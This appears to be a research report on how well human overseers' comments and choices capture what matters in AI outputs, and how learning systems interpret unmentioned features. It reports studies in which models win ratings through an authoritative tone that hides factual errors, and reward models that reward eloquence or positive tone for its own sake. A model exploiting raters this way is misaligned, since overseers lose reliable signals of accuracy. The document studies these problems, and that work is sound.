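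If mentions of defence showed how much people cared about it, changes in military spending should have had more effect on public opinion when mentions were high. Wlezien found no such difference. One weakness of the analysis is that dislike of Russia is itself an opinion, so it may partly reflect how important defence was to people. The percentages also describe changes in national totals over time, so they don't measure how well a particular voter's answer reflects what matters to that voter.

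Rewording the question doesn't separate importance from how badly things are going. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that people gave very similar answers when asked for the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem", and that these answers still mostly reflected what was going badly. The same may be true of overseers' comments. If complaints about accuracy become rarer after an update, the summaries may have become more accurate, or they may have become so badly written that overseers use their one sentence to complain about the prose instead.

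News coverage also affects which issues people name. Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan (2020), in *A Choice-Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate*, say that people often name issues they have heard a lot about, whether or not those issues matter to them personally. Johns, in *Measuring Issue Salience in British Elections*, found that voters who named the prominent issues of the 2005 British campaign were often not especially knowledgeable about them. Some may have taken the question to be about the national agenda rather than their own concerns.

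On the other side, Geer (1991) concluded from an experiment in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* that open comments do, on balance, reflect people's important concerns. Repass goes further in *Measuring Issues*, arguing that the issues voters name themselves are a major component of how they vote, while their answers to pollsters' ready-made questions don't correlate with their vote. Pollsters choose issues that politicians and the media are discussing, and voters with no opinion guess so as not to seem uninformed. The same criticism could apply to a master list if people tick objectives they have never cared about, although the low rating for the bogus objective suggests that the business students didn't tick indiscriminately.

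A stricter test is whether voters give more weight to the issues they name. Niemi and Bartels (1985), in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, describe earlier attempts to improve models of voting by weighting each issue by how important voters said it was. In two of these, one using ratings and the other partly using open answers, the weights made the models slightly worse. Bartle and Laycock (2012), in *Telling more than they can know?*, likewise found only limited evidence that British voters gave more weight to the issue they called most important. Yet across the whole electorate, the issues people named broadly matched those that most influenced votes.

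Both sides could be right. If nearly everyone votes on the economy and most people name it, the issue voters name will help explain their votes, even though the minority who name something else may care just as much about the economy. Developers would then be safer counting mentions across many overseers than inferring one overseer's priorities from that person's comments. But counting wouldn't correct an omission that most overseers share, and Wlezien's results suggest that national totals are themselves biased towards whatever is going wrong.

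### Which kind of importance

Bond and colleagues asked students to rate and rank importance, while Bartle and Laycock estimated it from votes. In this report's terms, the students' answers reflect considered importance and the votes reflect decision weight. Ittersum and colleagues found a similar split among the ten most common ways of measuring the importance of attributes. Methods agreed with each other when they were meant to measure the same dimension of importance and diverged when they were not. So people can rate one objective nearly as important as another even though it has much less influence on what they choose.

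How people rate a consideration can differ greatly from how much it affects their choices. In *Physician preferences for prescribing Chinese patent medicines during pregnancy*, physicians rated seven considerations and also chose between hypothetical treatments. Their ratings gave the considerations nearly equal shares of the total importance, from 12.6 to 15.8 percent. Safety for the fetus received 15.6 percent in the ratings but accounted for 71 percent in the choices. Weights inferred from choices depend on how much the options differ, so 71 percent isn't a general measure of how much physicians care about safety. But the ratings alone would not have shown how much fetal safety dominated these decisions.

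The difference between 7.4 and 6.8 in Study 3 might therefore correspond to a much larger difference in decision weight. It might also correspond to no difference in weight, because people can rate an objective highly without using it to choose. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that omitting objectives leads to worse decisions. To measure the difference in weight, researchers would need to infer each student's weights from their choices and compare the weights for listed and unlisted objectives.

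### How the three views fare

The students' results fit the view that people mention what comes to mind first, but only if importance helps to bring things to mind. Otherwise students wouldn't have listed 72 percent of their top five objectives and only 28 percent of the others. The week's preparation in Study 3 is harder to explain. If people simply recall more as time passes, the students should have listed more of their objectives than those who had a few minutes. Bond and colleagues suggest that people think about a decision from one narrow angle and recall only the objectives that this angle brings up, so extra time is little help without a new cue. (They went on to test ways of lengthening people's lists in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010).)

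The polls are easier to explain if people mention what a listener needs to know. If someone asks about the country's problems, a useful answer names what is going wrong, even if something else matters more. This might also explain why mothers and midwives leave out safety. But the business students had no obvious reason to hold back, since the researchers had asked for all their relevant objectives and couldn't have known a particular student's priorities in advance. In Study 1, most students left out at least one of their top five objectives, yet almost all listed something outside their top ten. A helpful person trying to save effort would leave out the minor points first, unless the important ones seemed too obvious to write down. Bond and colleagues don't report which objectives students omitted most often, so the students may have left some out because they seemed obvious.

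Bartle and Laycock's voters best fit the view that people reconstruct their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their judgements with theories they share with everyone around them. Such theories could be right about the average voter but wrong about the person answering. The internship students fit this view less well, because they hadn't yet made a choice to explain. A sceptic could still reject the ratings as a test, because a student who gives plausible answers on a blank page will also give plausible ratings on a list. However, Morris and colleagues found that people's ratings of familiar attributes matched their choices fairly closely, so the students' ratings deserve some trust. The ratings can't reveal influences that no student would think of and that weren't on the researchers' master list, such as which school the student visited last.

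## What human feedback on AI output covers and leaves out

Overseers' choices between outputs show which features affected their judgement, at least when there are enough choices to average over, while their written comments show which features they mentioned. Researchers need both from the same people about the same outputs to find out whether overseers leave out what matters less to them. Few datasets contain both, and most research uses only the choices.

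### What the choices reveal

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for the features behind people's choices between two responses in seven datasets, without choosing the features in advance. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one response's list from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to rebuild each difference using about four patterns from a fixed set of 32 per dataset. Because the network can use so few at a time, each pattern tends to match something a person could name, such as using emojis. A language model described each pattern from five pairs that showed it strongly, and the researchers kept the description only if it also fitted a separate sample of 300 pairs.

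They then estimated how each feature affected the choice:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma \ell)}}.$$

Here $z_j$ is how much more of feature $j$ response A has than response B, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The coefficient $\beta_j$ plays the same role as a weight in the Bradley–Terry model, though the researchers tested one feature at a time. The table gives some of their results as the percentage-point change in a response's predicted chance of winning when both responses are the same length.

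| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (a public site for comparing chatbots) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM (conversations that often concern contentious topics) | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
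| Community Alignment (responses written to reflect diverse values) | Emphasizes environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

On average, these features achieved about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93 percent for LMArena but only 30 percent for HH-RLHF, so much of what influenced people's choices in HH-RLHF remains unidentified.

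Choices can also mislead about importance. People in the Community Alignment dataset tended to reject responses that mentioned sustainability, even though 75 percent of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that the responses had brought up sustainability where it wasn't relevant. Someone planning a cheap weekend away may reject a lecture on eco-friendly hotels and still care a great deal about the climate.

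A dataset also can't show a preference about something that never varies within its pairs. PRISM and Community Alignment both told people to start conversations about values. PRISM took its responses from 21 different models, and they differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment had a single model write four responses with diverse values, and these differed more in content. A developer who used only PRISM might conclude that people care more about tone than content, when the responses they chose between just differed more in tone. Myers and Alpert describe the same problem with car safety.

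Factual accuracy is largely missing from these results for a different reason. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. Their method could therefore detect a preference for bullet points, but it could hardly detect a preference for accuracy, because that requires someone to check the responses.

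### Factual errors and overall scores

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark 900 texts for ten kinds of error. The texts included news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and most came from language models. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and statements that misrepresented the request had much smaller effects.

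Four kinds of error, including harmful content and bad grammar, had no measurable effect on the score. They were also the rarest, so this is little evidence of how much people would mind them. Rarity doesn't explain the weak effect of factual errors, though, because crowdworkers marked them in about 6 percent of texts and refusals in only 2 percent. Unreliable marking might explain some of it, because random mistakes in marking an error make its effect look smaller than it is. Crowdworkers' agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect.

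A second experiment shows how unreliable the marking was. The researchers instructed five models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers. They also carefully checked 300 of the responses themselves. The table gives the percentage of responses marked with each error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Misrepresents the request, crowdworkers | Misrepresents the request, researchers |
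|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about tone | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

The crowdworkers found the fewest factual errors in the authoritative responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages each come from 60 responses or fewer, and the researchers knew what they were testing, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the gap between 2.2 and 24.6 percent is large. If overseers wrote comments on responses like these, they would probably complain least about accuracy in the responses with the most errors.

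Crowdworkers also marked more factual errors in responses to a different prompt from the one shown, which Hosking and colleagues had included as an attention check. These responses were no more likely to be false than the others, and the instructions said to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression and then let it affect their judgement of each kind of error. This is close to what Nisbett and Wilson would expect. People who write "inaccurate" in a comment may therefore sometimes mean little more than "bad".

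### Whether there was time to check

Perhaps the crowdworkers cared about facts but had too little time to check them. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 for scoring a pair of responses and £0.60 for checking a pair for errors, and the median pay was more than £13 an hour. A typical crowdworker therefore spent less than 1.4 minutes scoring a pair or less than 2.8 minutes checking one for errors. In that time they had to read two responses and a prompt, which might contain a whole news article. Those checking for errors also had to consider up to ten kinds of error in each response. Hosking and colleagues told them to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, but they can't have had time to check many.

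If this is the explanation, an overseer who doesn't mention accuracy may not know whether the response is accurate. They may still have thought of accuracy, and may consider it the most important feature.

Lack of time probably explains a good deal, but there are reasons to doubt that it explains everything. Crowdworkers could find misrepresentations of the request without looking anything up, because the request was on the screen. But in responses without instructions about tone, they marked these only a third as often as the researchers did, and factual errors about a fifth as often. Checking a response against the request takes time too, so this shows only that access to the facts wasn't the sole obstacle. In the summaries experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, people missed errors even though they had no time limit.

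The effect of tone is harder to attribute to time alone, since the pay and the task were the same for cautious and authoritative responses. But a hurried reader might use tone to decide which claims to check. Both explanations would then apply, because the shortage of time would make people rely on whatever stands out. Researchers could test this by giving some overseers much more time. If tone then mattered less, overseers had been using it as a shortcut, but if it mattered just as much, confident wording must persuade people even when they have time to check.

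Neither outcome would show how much overseers care about accuracy once they know about an error. To learn that, researchers would have to point out the errors. Hosking and colleagues have some indirect evidence from people who both marked errors and gave overall scores. Their scores tracked nearly every kind of error more closely than the scores of people who had only scored. Hosking and colleagues interpret this as priming, meaning that looking for errors made people weigh them more. But the people who marked errors also had about twice as much time, and they may have lowered the score of a response they had just marked as false merely to be consistent.

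### What reaches the reward model

A reward model can learn features that influence overseers' choices even if nobody mentions them. Movva and colleagues tested this by reversing the 1,000 LMArena choices that most strongly reflected a dislike of refusals. In many of these, people had preferred an unsafe answer to a proper refusal. A reward model trained on the original choices picked the right answer on a safety test 8.9 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Training with the reversed choices raised this to 46.2 percent, with no loss on the other parts of the test.

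*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) compared a small open reward model with an earlier version that hadn't been trained on HH-RLHF's 160,800 comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo labeled the responses for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the "target" features that the training was supposed to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and a positive tone, were "spoiler" features that the model might learn by accident. *SEAL* then estimated how much each feature added to a response's reward when the others stayed the same.

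Before the training, the model scored harmless responses 0.85 points lower than harmful ones. Afterwards it scored them 2.09 points higher, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The extra score for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81. So overseers' choices can teach a model something important without written comments, but the model can still reward eloquence for its own sake.

To test whether surface changes could affect the reward model's judgments, Revel and colleagues had another language model rewrite 1 percent of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the overseers fell from 74 to 71 percent. Of the five features they examined, only positive tone had a statistically significant effect, and that effect was modest. When the rewriting made the preferred response sound less positive, the odds that the reward model would stop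 agreeing with the overseers rose by about 13 percent.

The remaining 26 percent of disagreements are hard to interpret. In the pairs where the model had disagreed with the overseers both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the overseers only 34 percent of the time. The overseers may have chosen carelessly, or the two models may miss the same things. In 73 percent of all the pairs, GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The choices in those pairs must have depended on something else, on chance, or on differences too fine for a yes-or-no label. Revel and colleagues warn that different language models would label some features differently, so the exact coefficients depend partly on the labeller.

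### What overseers write

Nvidia has released two large datasets in which people explain their choices in writing. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes the earlier one. Three to five people rated each response in a pair on five scales, chose between the two and wrote a justification. A language model classified 6,618 of these justifications by what they discussed. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports how closely the ratings of each feature followed ratings of overall helpfulness for the same set of responses. Helpfulness is a good stand-in for preference because the difference in helpfulness between two responses correlated at 0.90 with people's preferences between them.

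| Feature | Justifications that discuss it | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness or completeness | 61.4% | 0.94 |
| Coherence or clarity | 30.3% | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 23.6% | 0.06 |
| Complexity of language | 8.0% | 0.18 |

People discussed correctness most, and it was also the best predictor of helpfulness. This is some evidence that people mention what matters most to their decisions, though the same people rated both correctness and helpfulness, so an overall impression could have affected both ratings. People seem to mention verbosity because it is easy to see. They discussed it three times as often as complexity, although it predicted helpfulness less well. But the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness only shows whether more verbose responses were consistently better or worse. If people penalized a rambling answer in one pair and a skimpy answer in the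 next, length could have decided both choices and still produced a correlation near zero.

The 61.4 percent for correctness also overstates how often people wrote about truth. When Wang and colleagues used the language model to identify narrower topics, it found that people discussed how informative a response was in 63.7 percent of justifications and how truthful it was in only 16.0 percent. The guidelines told people to search the internet when they were unsure of a fact, so they had more encouragement to check than many overseers do. Many pairs may have contained no falsehoods worth mentioning. Without an independent check of the responses, we can't tell how often people didn't mention truthfulness because the responses were accurate and how often because they missed errors.

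These justifications were also partly prompted. The writers had just rated correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and their guidelines ranked instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Overseers given an empty text box and no guidelines might mention other things.

Wang and colleagues draw conclusions from what people left out. Only 5.9 percent of justifications discussed stylistic qualities such as friendliness or humor, and 1.4 percent discussed whether a response matched the user's views or writing style. The researchers infer that their guidance kept people focused on substance. They also infer that complexity barely affected preferences, because few justifications mentioned it. The weak correlation between complexity and preference supports that second inference. For style and flattery, their only evidence is how rarely people mentioned them, and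 they note that earlier research found these qualities had a substantial influence on judgements. People who have read guidance to judge on substance are unlikely to write that a response agreed with them, even if that agreement affected their choice.

### Shorter comments and code

Nvidia's later dataset lets us see what overseers leave out when they have less room. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 people and limited the justifications to one or two sentences. Their average length was 215 characters, down from 483 in the earlier dataset. For each feature, the researchers counted the justifications that contained at least one word from a list. Words about correctness appeared in 67.7 percent of the longer justifications and 49.4 percent of the shorter ones, and words about verbosity appeared in 46.5 and 31.2 percent.

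(Such counts are fragile. The 2024 paper reports correctness words in only 12.9 percent of its own justifications, using the same word list. The comparison here relies on the 2025 paper's figures for both datasets.)

Mentions of correctness seem to have fallen more than mentions of verbosity, but a long comment can mention a feature several times, lose some of those mentions and still count as mentioning it. If mentions fall at random, with an average of $m$ per justification, the share with at least one is $1-e^{-m}$, so $m=-\ln(1-\text{share})$. By this estimate, $m$ falls from 1.13 to 0.68 for correctness and from 0.63 to 0.37 for verbosity, a drop of about 40 percent in both cases. If people with less room had kept what mattered most, mentions of correctness should have fallen proportionally less, especially since the guidelines said that verbosity should rarely affect the ranking. The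 comparison is rough because the datasets differ in their prompts and contributors, and people can use words like "thorough" to praise completeness as well as length.

Contributors to the computer code portion of the later dataset had worked in software engineering, and their guidelines asked them to consider whether the code had enough explanatory comments and followed established style. Words about verbosity appeared in 38.0 percent of their justifications, compared with 31.3 percent for general topics, and words about complexity appeared in 12.5 percent, compared with 8.6 percent. Wang and colleagues attribute both differences to the guidelines. If they are right, contributors wrote more about what the guidelines had just brought to their attention.

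Words about correctness were also more common for code, at 55.1 percent, but the word list can't separate remarks about readability from remarks about bugs. "Missing" might refer to an explanatory comment or to a step without which the program crashes. Researchers who study code review, in which programmers check each other's changes, do classify comments this way. The same classification would help here, though a high share of readability comments wouldn't by itself show that reviewers overlook defects, since the code may mostly work. Unlike with medical summaries, researchers can run the code and count the failures that nobody mentioned.

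### Comparing reasons with choices

Movva and colleagues took 5,000 response pairs with written explanations from Community Alignment and had a language model judge whether each explanation matched any of the four or so features on which the responses differed most. It did in 60.4 percent of cases, compared with 33.3 percent for four features chosen at random from those that didn't distinguish the pair. People therefore tend to write about real differences between the responses. This doesn't show that those differences influenced their choices, because, in Nisbett and Wilson's terms, an outsider who compared the two responses could have named the same ones.

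PRISM is useful because it records what people say they want before they see any responses. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers 1,500 people, and *PRISM-X* (2026) describes how they took part. They first wrote two to five sentences about how an AI system should behave, and described their own values. Then they talked to chatbots and rated up to four responses to their opening message on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

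*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), the closest comparison so far, uses these data and finds that people's stated priorities and reported reasons corresponded to the attributes they perceived in responses. On average, however, the priorities had almost no relationship to the text features that the researchers measured as stand-ins for those attributes. People who say they value accuracy may well reward responses that *seem* accurate to them, which would fit Hosking and colleagues' results on tone. The stand-ins may also have been poor measures. The relationship was stronger for specific requests, as people who asked for a certain length weighted length accordingly in their ratings. A developer could therefore learn more from "keep it under 200 words" than from "be clear".

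None of these studies tests whether the features that overseers leave out of their comments carry less weight in their choices. Researchers could test this by splitting each overseer's comparisons in half. They would calculate how often the overseer's comments mention each feature in one half, then estimate how much weight each feature has in the overseer's choices in the other. If overseers leave out what matters less, features they rarely mention should have low weights.

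Taking comments from one half of the comparisons and choices from the other keeps a made-up reason from looking like a perfect predictor. Suppose length has no influence on an overseer's choices, but the overseer mentions it whenever it happens to favor the response they chose. If comments and choices came from the same comparisons, length would predict the overseer's choice every time they mentioned it.

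Such a study would need many comparisons from each person. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that estimates of individual weights from short histories did not reproduce well, whereas Morris and colleagues had each participant make 100 choices. Community Alignment is a reasonable place to start because it identifies its contributors, many of whom rated a large number of conversations. Someone would still have to check the responses for factual errors and confirm that accuracy varied enough within pairs.

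The study should also point out the errors to half of the overseers before they choose. Otherwise, an error that nobody notices would affect neither the choices nor the comments, and accuracy would appear unimportant in both. If accuracy gained a large weight once overseers were shown the errors, its earlier absence from their comments would have reflected what they had noticed rather than how much they cared.

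## How a learning system interprets what was not mentioned

Developers decide how a learning system interprets an overseer's omissions. A literal learner updates only on the features a comment names, so "clearer, and gets to the point" raises its weights for clarity and brevity and leaves accuracy alone. A pragmatic learner also updates on the features left out, usually inferring that the overseer doesn't care much about them. This inference relies on Grice's maxims in assuming that a helpful speaker would have mentioned anything important. Pragmatic learners have often done better in experiments, but nearly all of those experiments made it hard for people to overlook or forget an important feature.

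### A penalty for unmentioned features

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of learner in a game. The learner steers a robot around a screen to collect colored shapes worth between −10 and 10 points, but can't see their values. A teacher who can see them sends chat messages after each of ten rounds.

The literal learner gives each message a sentiment score $\zeta$ between −30 and 30, using software that rates how positive a text is. It then works out which features the message is about. "The light-blue squares are high valued" is about one feature. "Good job" doesn't name any, so the learner applies it to whatever it has just collected. The values come from a linear regression,

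$$\zeta=\sum_k f_k\,w_k+\text{noise},$$

where $f_k$ is feature $k$'s share of the message and $w_k$ is the feature's estimated value. Every estimate starts at 0 with a variance of 25, and the noise has a variance of 0.5. A message about a single feature therefore moves that feature's estimate to $\frac{25}{25.5}\,\zeta$, or about 98 percent of the sentiment score. The message about light-blue squares scores 13, so their estimated value rises to 12.7 and everything else stays at 0.

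The pragmatic learner has two extra rules. It treats a message with no detectable sentiment, such as "pink circles", as moderate praise. After each update, it also makes a second update, as if the teacher had sent a message scoring −30 about every feature the first message didn't concern. No real message can score lower, so the learner treats leaving a feature out as the harshest possible criticism of it.

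Sumers and colleagues justify the second rule by assuming that unmentioned features are useless for making decisions. But a useless feature should have a value of 0, and repeated negative updates push the estimate below 0. If a developer applied the same rule to summaries, praise that mentioned only clarity would teach the system that accuracy was bad. The rule probably did less harm in the game, where teachers rarely described objects to avoid, so an unmentioned object was less likely to be worth collecting.

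The researchers recruited 148 new teachers and paired each with an artificial learner. The literal learner earned 34.7 percent of the highest possible score on average, and the pragmatic learner earned 42.8 percent. Human learners in an earlier round had earned 44.3 percent, partly because they could see their scores after each round, which the artificial learners couldn't. The pragmatic learner's advantage over the literal one was statistically significant, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it came from the rule about omissions, because treating "pink circles" as praise would have helped on its own.

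### Swapping the values nobody mentioned

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to comparisons. A person chooses between two options and says which features mattered, and the method treats all other features as irrelevant to that choice. Swapping the two options' values for an irrelevant feature should not change the choice, so the method creates a new pair with those values swapped and gives it the original label. In the paper's example, someone who picks a mushroom for its color and shape should still pick it if the two mushrooms' weights were swapped.

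If the options differ on $m$ unmentioned features, the method can swap any combination of them, which gives $2^m-1$ new pairs from one comment. Someone who names one feature out of six can supply up to 31 extra comparisons. If one of the five omitted features did matter, the method would have swapped its values in 16 of those 31 pairs.

The full method also asks people which option they prefer on individual features. Peng and colleagues first tested it with simulated users, who judged mushrooms with six features, such as smell and texture. Tastiness depended on one, three or all six of them. The simulated users always chose correctly and named every feature that mattered. The full method learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than a learner that saw only the choices, and its advantage was largest when a single feature mattered. That makes sense, because a user who names one feature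 leaves five for the method to swap, while a user who names all six leaves none.

They then divided 36 recruits into three groups of 12. One group only compared mushrooms, another also compared individual features, and the third did both and described what mattered. Participants learned to calculate a mushroom's tastiness from a reward function, then answered 30 questions using six such functions. The full method again learned best, especially when few features mattered. People who wrote descriptions didn't find the task significantly harder or more frustrating than people who only made comparisons, but with 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

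### When the omitted feature matters most

Suppose the true reward for a summary is its clarity plus three times its accuracy. An overseer correctly prefers summary A to summary B, but mentions only clarity. The method then swaps the accuracy scores:

| Summary | Clarity | Accuracy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| A with B's accuracy | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| B with A's accuracy | 1 | 4 | 13 |

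After the swap, B is better, by 13 to 9, but the new label still marks A as better. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the overseer would choose the altered A only $1/(1+e^{4})$, or 1.8 percent, of the time, so the method has turned a correct choice into a training example that is almost certainly wrong.

More comparisons don't fix this. Let $u$ be the weight on clarity times the difference in clarity, and $v$ the weight on accuracy times the difference in accuracy. The original label depends on $u+v$ and the new label on $u-v$, so fitting both means maximizing

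$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u+v)}}\times\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u-v)}}.$$

For any value of $u$, this product is largest when $v=0$. If overseers never mention accuracy, every comparison is paired with a mirror image, and the best-fitting weight on accuracy is exactly zero, no matter how consistently the overseers chose accurate summaries. A learner that ignored the comments and used only the choices would do better.

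Occasional mentions of accuracy help less than one might hope. Consider summaries that are equally clear but differ by one point on accuracy. With a true weight of 3, overseers choose the more accurate one 95 percent of the time. Suppose one comment in five mentions accuracy. The other four comparisons and their mirror images make eight examples, of which exactly half favor the accurate summary. Overall, the accurate summary wins

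$$\frac{0.95+4}{9}=55\%$$

of the time, and the learned weight falls from 3 to 0.2.

Swapping is harmless if the two summaries are equally accurate, because nothing changes. It therefore also works for car buyers who don't mention safety because they see no difference in safety between the cars. Peng and colleagues considered replacing unmentioned values with any possible value, but chose to swap only the values in the pair because this was more cautious. I think they were right, because using any possible value could record that a summary scoring 3 for clarity and 0 for accuracy beats one scoring 1 for clarity and 4 for accuracy, even if the overseer had compared two equally accurate summaries.

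The new label is also correct when the difference in accuracy is too small to outweigh the difference in clarity. It is wrong when the omitted feature contributed more to the choice than the named ones, as in the table, where accuracy added 6 points to A's lead and clarity added 2. Overseers may often leave out features this important. The business students that Bond and colleagues studied left out more than a quarter of their top five objectives.

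### Why the experiments didn't reveal the problem

The simulated users in the mushroom experiment couldn't omit an important feature, because the researchers had programmed them to name every feature that mattered. The human participants could have omitted one, but they had the reward function in front of them and had just used it to calculate scores. They didn't have to work out what they cared about, and they couldn't overlook a feature the way an overseer overlooks a false sentence. There were only six features, all easy to see and name. When one or three mattered, naming all the relevant ones took little effort, and the features people left out were usually irrelevant.

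The teachers in the robot game had similar advantages. They could see what every object was worth, and the objects differed only in color and shape. Sumers and colleagues deliberately chose colors and shapes that were easy to name.

Peng and colleagues also ran a harder test with descriptions that real people had written for Lin and colleagues' flight-booking game. Each flight had eight features, such as price, airline and number of stops, and each feature had a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. If those weights were equally likely, only 1.6 features were irrelevant on average. Yet one person wrote just "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". Swapping must often have changed features that mattered, but the full method still beat ordinary comparisons across 20 sets of weights.

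This is the best evidence that a pragmatic learner can tolerate incomplete comments. Lin and colleagues noticed that people tended to mention the features with the most extreme weights, so the ones they left out were probably minor. A learner with few comparisons may do well to ignore minor features, since it has very little data for estimating their weights. But these people could see their weights, and some of the full method's advantage may come from its questions about individual features.

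*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar assumption about omissions, but other evidence can override it. The method uses people's demonstrations and instructions, such as "Stay away from the laptop", to teach a robot arm to carry a coffee mug. A language model marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant to the instruction. One version of the method sets the unmarked numbers to zero. The other adds random noise to each unmarked number and penalizes the reward model if its output changes.

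Setting numbers to zero and using a penalty both outperformed a model without marks when the marks were correct. When the language model supplied the marks and made mistakes, the penalty still worked well, but setting numbers to zero worked poorly. Hwang and colleagues suggest that setting numbers to zero discarded needed information.

The advantage of a penalty is easy to see if the reward is a weighted sum. Adding noise $\varepsilon$ to accuracy changes the reward by $w\varepsilon$, where $w$ is the weight on accuracy. With noise spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the paper, the average penalty is proportional to

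$$E\,|w\varepsilon|=\tfrac12|w|.$$

Training then balances this penalty against how well the weight explains people's behavior. If overseers keep choosing accurate summaries, the weight on accuracy can stay above zero even though nobody mentions it, so a mild penalty is much safer than swapping. But the simulated instructions in these experiments came from the features in the true reward, so the experiments don't show how well the penalty works when people forget something important.

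### Instructions and descriptions

The benefit of pragmatic learning also depends on what kind of remark people make. In *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues had 99 people act as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. Guides could instruct a tourist to take a particular kind, such as spotted green mushrooms, or describe the value of a single feature, such as "green is worth 2".

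A literal learner told to take a particular mushroom does so if it can find one, and otherwise picks at random. The pragmatic learner uses Bayes' rule to infer which feature values would have led a helpful guide to make the remark. The researchers calculated each learner's average reward across all the mushroom patches a tourist might visit. For the 1,203 instructions, the pragmatic learner earned 0.42 more than the literal one, a large gain given that a perfect learner would average 1.75. For the 1,569 descriptions, it earned 0.07 less.

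The gain on instructions is unsurprising, because a literal learner can't apply an instruction to a patch without that mushroom. The loss on descriptions is small but more relevant to overseers, whose comments usually describe features. One likely cause, according to Sumers and colleagues, is that their pragmatic learner allowed for guides who exaggerate to influence the tourist's choice, for instance by saying that spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1. Real guides almost always told the truth, so the learner gave too little weight to accurate statements. The loss therefore shows that a wrong assumption about how people talk can make a pragmatic learner worse than a literal one, but it doesn't show that omissions misled the learner.

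In the robot game, the pragmatic rules helped most with descriptions. Teachers there wrote freely, so treating "pink circles" on its own as praise could recover a meaning that the literal learner missed. The mushroom guides, by contrast, chose their remarks from menus, and every description came with a number.

The mushroom experiment also removed any effect of salience by design. Colors may stand out more than textures, so the researchers randomized which features had which values. They tested participants on the value of every feature and let them look up the values at any time. This was a sensible way to study how people choose a helpful remark, but it can't show what happens when people comment on whatever stands out.

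### Which mistake is safer

A developer who can't tell whether overseers omit features on purpose can ask which wrong assumption would do more harm. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied this question for robots that learn from demonstrations. In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal along a pavement and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If the grass is allowed, someone who is just walking is equally likely to take either route, while someone teaching the robot would cross the grass to show that it is allowed.

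Suppose the robot starts with even odds. A literal robot assumes that the person is simply walking and lowers the probability that grass is allowed to

$$\frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12+1}=\frac13 .$$

A pragmatic robot assumes that the person is teaching, so when the person doesn't mention something a teacher would have mentioned, the robot gives it zero probability of being true. If the person wasn't teaching, the robot has ruled out something that may well be true. A system makes the same kind of error when it takes an overseer's silence about accuracy as proof that accuracy doesn't matter.

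Milli and Dragan prove that assuming too much teaching is the worse mistake whenever the person and robot share a goal. Write $U$ for how well they do together. Then

$$U(\text{teacher, literal})\;\ge\;U(\text{non-teacher, literal})\;\ge\;U(\text{non-teacher, pragmatic}).$$

If a person's efforts to teach a literal robot don't make things worse, the robot does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who isn't teaching. With someone who isn't teaching, a literal robot does at least as well as a pragmatic one, because it is the best possible match for that person. A literal robot that misreads a teacher therefore does at least as well as a pragmatic robot that misreads a non-teacher.

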